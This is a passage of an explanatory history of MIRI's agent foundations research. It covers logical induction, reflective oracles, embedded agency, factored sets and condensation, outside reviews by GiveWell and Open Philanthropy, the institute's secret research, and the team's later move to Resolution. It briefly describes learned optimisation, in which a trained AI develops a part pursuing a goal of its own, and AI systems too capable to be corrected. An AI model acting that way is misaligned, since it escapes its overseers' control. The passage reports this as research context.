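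Prices are hard to set because they depend on what traders do, and traders respond to prices. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will make money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues ruled out such strategies by requiring that orders change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

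The algorithm goes through a list of all efficiently computable traders. On day n it does roughly the following:

1. It combines the orders of the first n traders into those of a single "supertrader", with a limit on how much each of them can lose.
2. It searches for prices at which the supertrader's orders for the day could gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. "Almost nothing" means at most 1/2ⁿ dollars.

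The supertrader can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1 in total. No trader on the list can exploit the market, because if one could, the supertrader would make unlimited gains by including that trader's orders.

### What the prices learn, and when

Many properties follow from the criterion because some trader could get rich if the prices lacked them. One such property is convergence, which means that the price of every statement approaches a limit. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than one share. In the limit, provable statements cost $1, refutable ones cost nothing, and the prices of all the others obey the laws of probability.

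That isn't very impressive on its own, because a reasoner could achieve it by pricing every statement at zero and raising the price to $1 when a proof is found. The more interesting theorem, provability induction, is about patterns that the prices reflect long before the proofs are found. If a computer can quickly write down a sequence of provable statements, one for each day, then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs are.

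For example, suppose that a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to check an input is to run the program, which takes one day for the first input, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on, up to 10¹⁹ days for the 20th. For every large enough n, a logical inductor will nevertheless give a high probability to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n. If it kept charging less than 90 cents for such statements, a trader could repeatedly buy one, wait for the proof and collect the dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

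The prices settle on the right frequency when there is no pattern to find. For example, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has 12 of them. They designed it for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. No algorithm could have all 17, because some conflict. In particular, a computable method that is consistent in the limit can't also be guaranteed to become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more examples.

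The algorithm has severe limits, though. MIRI described it as "computable (though inefficient)", and it is very inefficient, because it searches for prices by brute force and the number of traders grows every day. The theorems also don't guarantee useful probabilities by any particular date. If a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite gain from a finite number of bad days. Nor does the algorithm select which questions are worth thinking about, which an agent with limited time would have to do.

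### Agents inside the world

A logical inductor has beliefs but takes no actions. An agent that acts among others as capable as itself faces a regress, because it has to predict agents who are predicting it. Benya Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle, which no computer can run, answers questions about programs that may toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. Each question has the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. In the remaining cases it may answer at random, which avoids a paradox when a program asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes with a probability of exactly 1/2, the program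 outputs 1 exactly half the time, and either answer is allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once. They also proved that agents who use it to maximise their expected reward reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Demski and Garrabrant gave the wider subject its present name in "Embedded Agency" (2018), an informal survey that states four problems rather than proving theorems. Decision theory is the problem of how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models is the problem of how to reason about a world too large for the agent to hold even one fully accurate description of it. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more intelligent successor that will still serve the original goals, although the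 agent can't foresee everything the successor will do. Subsystem alignment is the problem of searching for solutions without creating a part that works towards a goal of its own, as in learned optimisation. Demski and Garrabrant warned that these are all aspects of one problem. Others have since made parts of it more exact. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove, using a variant of AIXI, that the failures people usually attribute to AIXI do occur.

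Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets are a method for working out which of several variables came first. Suppose one bit is 1 with a probability of 80%, and a faulty machine copies it, flipping it 10% of the time. The two bits are correlated, but the standard method, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, can't determine which is the copy from data on these two variables alone. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) started instead from the four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and considered every way to split them into independent factors. There are four: first bit and second bit; first bit and whether the bits differ; second bit and whether they differ; or a single factor with four values. In the data, the first bit is independent of whether the bits differ, while the second bit isn't. Unless this independence is a coincidence, the first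 bit and whether the bits differ depend on separate factors. The second bit depends on the factors of both, so it comes after the first. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, which connects factored sets to data, is roughly that two variables depend on separate factors exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, but it applies only to finite sets of outcomes.

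Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, is about when two reasoners will divide the world into the same concepts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so it helps to put shared material, such as differential equations, in its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that if two such systems organise the same data nearly perfectly, their contents approximately correspond, though not necessarily one to one. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat wrote that under weaker conditions each concept in one system is determined by a small set of concepts in the other. The example given is a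 collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls and each die contributes to many observations. The biases are the concepts that good systems have in common. Eisenstat wanted less artificial examples, and Demski noted that some data can't be organised nearly perfectly.

### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

A natural objection is that none of these results bear on the systems people are building, because today's most capable AI systems are trained neural networks. Nobody programs them to set prices against a supertrader, yet they make useful guesses about unproved mathematics. A reader raised a version of this objection when the agenda came out. Commenting on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI, and thought that the two would have to develop together. MIRI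 was not wholly committed to theory either, and in 2016 it planned to spend about half of its research time on the machine learning agenda.

Soares and Fallenstein replied that they wanted to understand the problem, not to design a system. They compared their work to the early theory of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but without the idea it would be hard to justify expecting a practical chess program to play well. Soares and Fallenstein granted that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but they thought this order was too dangerous for AI more capable than people.

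This is a good answer to the complaint that logical induction is too slow to use, since Shannon's ideal player is too slow as well. It also means the success of neural networks doesn't refute the agenda, which allowed for powerful AI arriving before anyone understood it. But Shannon's tree was useful because chess programmers could see how their shortcuts approximated it. For agent foundations to play the same role, someone would have to show that trained networks approximate one of these ideals, or use the theory to predict something about those networks, and little of this has been done so far.

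Learned optimisation is the clearest link, because it turns subsystem alignment into a question about training that researchers can study experimentally. Condensation could provide another. Demski suggested applying it to a neural network's internal activity to find concepts that people can interpret, but also pointed out that the theory ignores the resources that computation requires, which is a serious gap in a theory of how real systems think.

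Jeremy Gillen now works on agent foundations with Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he described their aim as "new theory for understanding minds". He expects this work, like most AI safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks efforts to delay its arrival are generally more urgent.

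## Outside reviews, staff accounts and later careers

### GiveWell's critique

People kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to review the Singularity Institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not recommend it. GiveWell endorsed the conclusion, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own.

Karnofsky put the probability of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an AI that the Singularity Institute had built and believed to be Friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

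Karnofsky also doubted that the AI had to act on its own. Google Maps scores many routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A far more capable AI could likewise be a "tool" that works out the best action and explains it to people instead of carrying it out. People could then use the tool to study how to build a safe agent. The Singularity Institute had published almost nothing on this option. Karnofsky also thought it over 90% likely that the idea of "Friendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or confused, partly because specialised AI would come first and change the world so much.

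He was just as critical of the organisation, which he said published little for its size, had few impressive endorsements, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its staff were unusually rational. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He concluded that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money.

Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence. He thought others were wrong but admitted that the Singularity Institute had never answered them clearly in writing. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then published replies. They argued that tools can also have dangerous hidden flaws, and that people will want agents because agents are more powerful. They added that even if the first six teams build only tools, the seventh can still build an agent.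 Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought that such a reckless team would probably ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to what the institute now recommends.

By 2016 he had changed his mind about much of this. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he recalled assuming that AI experts had strong arguments against the institute's worries but weren't bothering to state them. Conversations with people in the field and the warm reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* convinced him that the experts mostly had no such arguments. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which might make agents easier to build than tools. The institute had improved its operations as well.

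### Open Philanthropy's first grant

Karnofsky was by then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving the institute about $1.5 million a year for two years. It settled on a single grant of $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research.

The decision followed an unusually thorough review. The institute picked five recent results that it thought were particularly good, favouring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed some of the papers. Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the institute's research agenda.

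Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting proof software to reason reliably about systems like itself, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This looks like the most important of their criticisms, because AI has since developed mostly through deep learning.

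Before the review, the institute had predicted that even if it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, their opinions were weak evidence of whether the research was valuable, and Open Philanthropy had no good way to find out.

This uncertainty was one reason Open Philanthropy gave some money anyway. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about the institute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward the institute for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, although it believed the institute's undiplomatic style had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest so far and that it hoped to double the research team again.

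### Dewey's assessment and the second grant

Dewey gave a fuller opinion in mid-2017, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. That phrase was the institute's name for the part of agent foundations that aims at a complete, principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Dewey had many conversations about the work but had trouble getting a crisp argument for it, and eventually reconstructed one. The argument was that nobody will be able to correct some advanced AI systems once they are capable enough, that even small mistakes in their design could be catastrophic, and that people who don't understand how an AI ought to reason will make many such mistakes. People should therefore gain that understanding before designing such systems.

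Dewey agreed with much of this, but thought the research had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. No one seemed to have used a complete theory of this kind, even AIXI, the best-known example, to fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic either, but Dewey saw a problem with relying on their lack of interest. The institute's work on decision theory had also won few advocates among philosophers, and Dewey was fairly sure that it was good philosophy.

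Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% after taking other alignment research into account. The most promising alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based largely on Christiano's ideas. If it worked, there would be little need for the institute's theory.

Soares replied in the comments that the institute didn't expect every bug to cause a catastrophe, and that a serious flaw would most likely result in an AI that didn't work. Soares worried instead about early decisions that seem minor but are very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. Soares didn't think each problem on the agenda needed its own disaster scenario, because better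 theory would help with many kinds of failure at once.

Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was also more concrete, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would eventually come up in the institute's approach too. Developers have since trained AI on human writing and feedback, much as Dewey hoped, but this hasn't made alignment reliable enough to show that deeper theory is unnecessary. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still counted the research among the "most controversial and ambitious" approaches to AI safety.

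Dewey was ambivalent about paying for the institute to expand. Later in 2017, however, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main reason was one very positive review of the work on logical induction. In 2016 the result had been unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. The new reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning.

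The grant more than doubled the institute's yearly income from this source, though it was based largely on one person's opinion. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research on balance, but now had better grounds for thinking it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

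### Private research and its results

Outsiders could not review the private research that began in 2017, which the institute's leaders withheld for fear of bringing dangerous AI sooner. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalled learning almost nothing about the secret projects that many colleagues were working on. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other about their work, since the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead they were to tell an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted to publish a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, but met with the objection that serious public discussion of the question would make it arrive earlier.

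Soares wrote in response to a follow-up post by Taylor that many of its claims had some truth in them but were distorted, and that the two had regularly misunderstood each other before Taylor left. One disagreement was about a plan for how people might use advanced AI to end the period of greatest danger. Soares had been less confident in the plan than Taylor's account implied, and thought Taylor might have taken "we" to mean the institute when Soares meant humanity. Neither point contradicts what Taylor wrote about the secrecy rules.

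Demski, who stayed until 2024, also criticized secret research. Demski thought it went significantly slower without the feedback that public work gets, although some colleagues disagreed. People at the institute had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers made a good enough discovery, but Demski never found out exactly what.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Taylor later judged the private research worse than the institute's earlier public work, but acknowledged that disillusionment might have affected this opinion. Taylor left soon after the private research began and can't have seen much of it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the ideas were poor or the researchers ran out of time.

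More recently, an employee answering potential donors, and speaking only for themselves, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear whether this push was the last part of the work that Soares had written off in 2020 or something separate. When someone in the discussion asked for a list of the institute's recent projects and their costs, the employee replied that the institute wanted to stay free to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who wanted a specific product should give it less.

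### The end of the agent foundations team

The leaders spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan, while supporting agent foundations on a small scale. In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The leaders had been pleasantly surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. In a poll of most of the institute's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until general AI.

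Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should find ways to become more intelligent before trying to align such systems. This brought them close to Karnofsky's 2012 objection that even the best human team would probably fail.

The announcement included a dissent from one member of staff, who thought research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term. They thought strong technical evidence might persuade regulators and AI companies more effectively than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader feared that the institute would gain little political influence and put people off technical research. That was a reasonable worry, since many of them had taken up the subject because of the institute.

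The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in the time available. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own funds and the institute as its legal sponsor, but decided to part ways.

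One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would drop research that could make use of the pause. A staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations in particular. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter now thought the researchers would be better off somewhere that believed in their work and let them set their own agenda, and was trying to help them find a legal sponsor.

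Funding was harder to find. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure, and later on grant applications and a job search. A little over a month after losing the post, Demski still had no funding and opened a Patreon page for monthly donations. Someone quickly signed up for the $500 tier, and readers urged Demski to add higher ones. Demski didn't expect donations to become a main source of income, but kept working on agent foundations because several people inside and outside the institute had advised it. AFFINE, a network for supporting the field, raised only small sums.

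### Resolution

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new team at Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that launched under the name Sequent. Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution is looking for principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can control. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI heavily in its research.

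Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded Resolution $160 million. Resolution reported that $108 million is guaranteed and that the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant supports Resolution as a whole, and agent foundations is only one of Resolution's subjects, so it doesn't show that the funder has changed its opinion of agent foundations since 2016.

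Gillen says the team has started on three projects. One is about how minds form concepts and builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation. Another is about trust and legitimacy and is related to Demski's work on when one intelligent system can rely on another, as in robust delegation. The third is a search for better foundations for game theory.

Before joining Resolution, Gillen worried that its work on automating alignment research might also make AI more capable, which would leave less time to make it safe. He expects Resolution to avoid research that does this, but wrote that the team's arrival was not an endorsement of everything else there. He was also unsure how much AI would speed up the team's own work. One reason for doubt is that much of agent foundations consists of looking for the right definitions. Resolution's founders themselves think that choosing good definitions may be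 the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI is not yet as good at this as the best human researchers.

### Where the others went

Muehlhauser later did research for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy attributed the judgements behind its 2016 grant to Karnofsky, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, not to Muehlhauser. Critch moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Benson-Tilsen founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology for altering the genes of future children. This work is related to MIRI's aims, since Yudkowsky and Soares hope that more intelligent people will one day solve alignment.

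Hubinger went to Anthropic but may have left. A wiki page edited in October 2026 describes Hubinger as "formerly at Anthropic", which is weak evidence without a statement from Hubinger or the company.

Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality and then worked there. Taylor did some forecasting of AI progress after leaving MIRI, and Shulman became an associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The current posts of all three are unclear. There is no clear evidence that Fallenstein has left MIRI.
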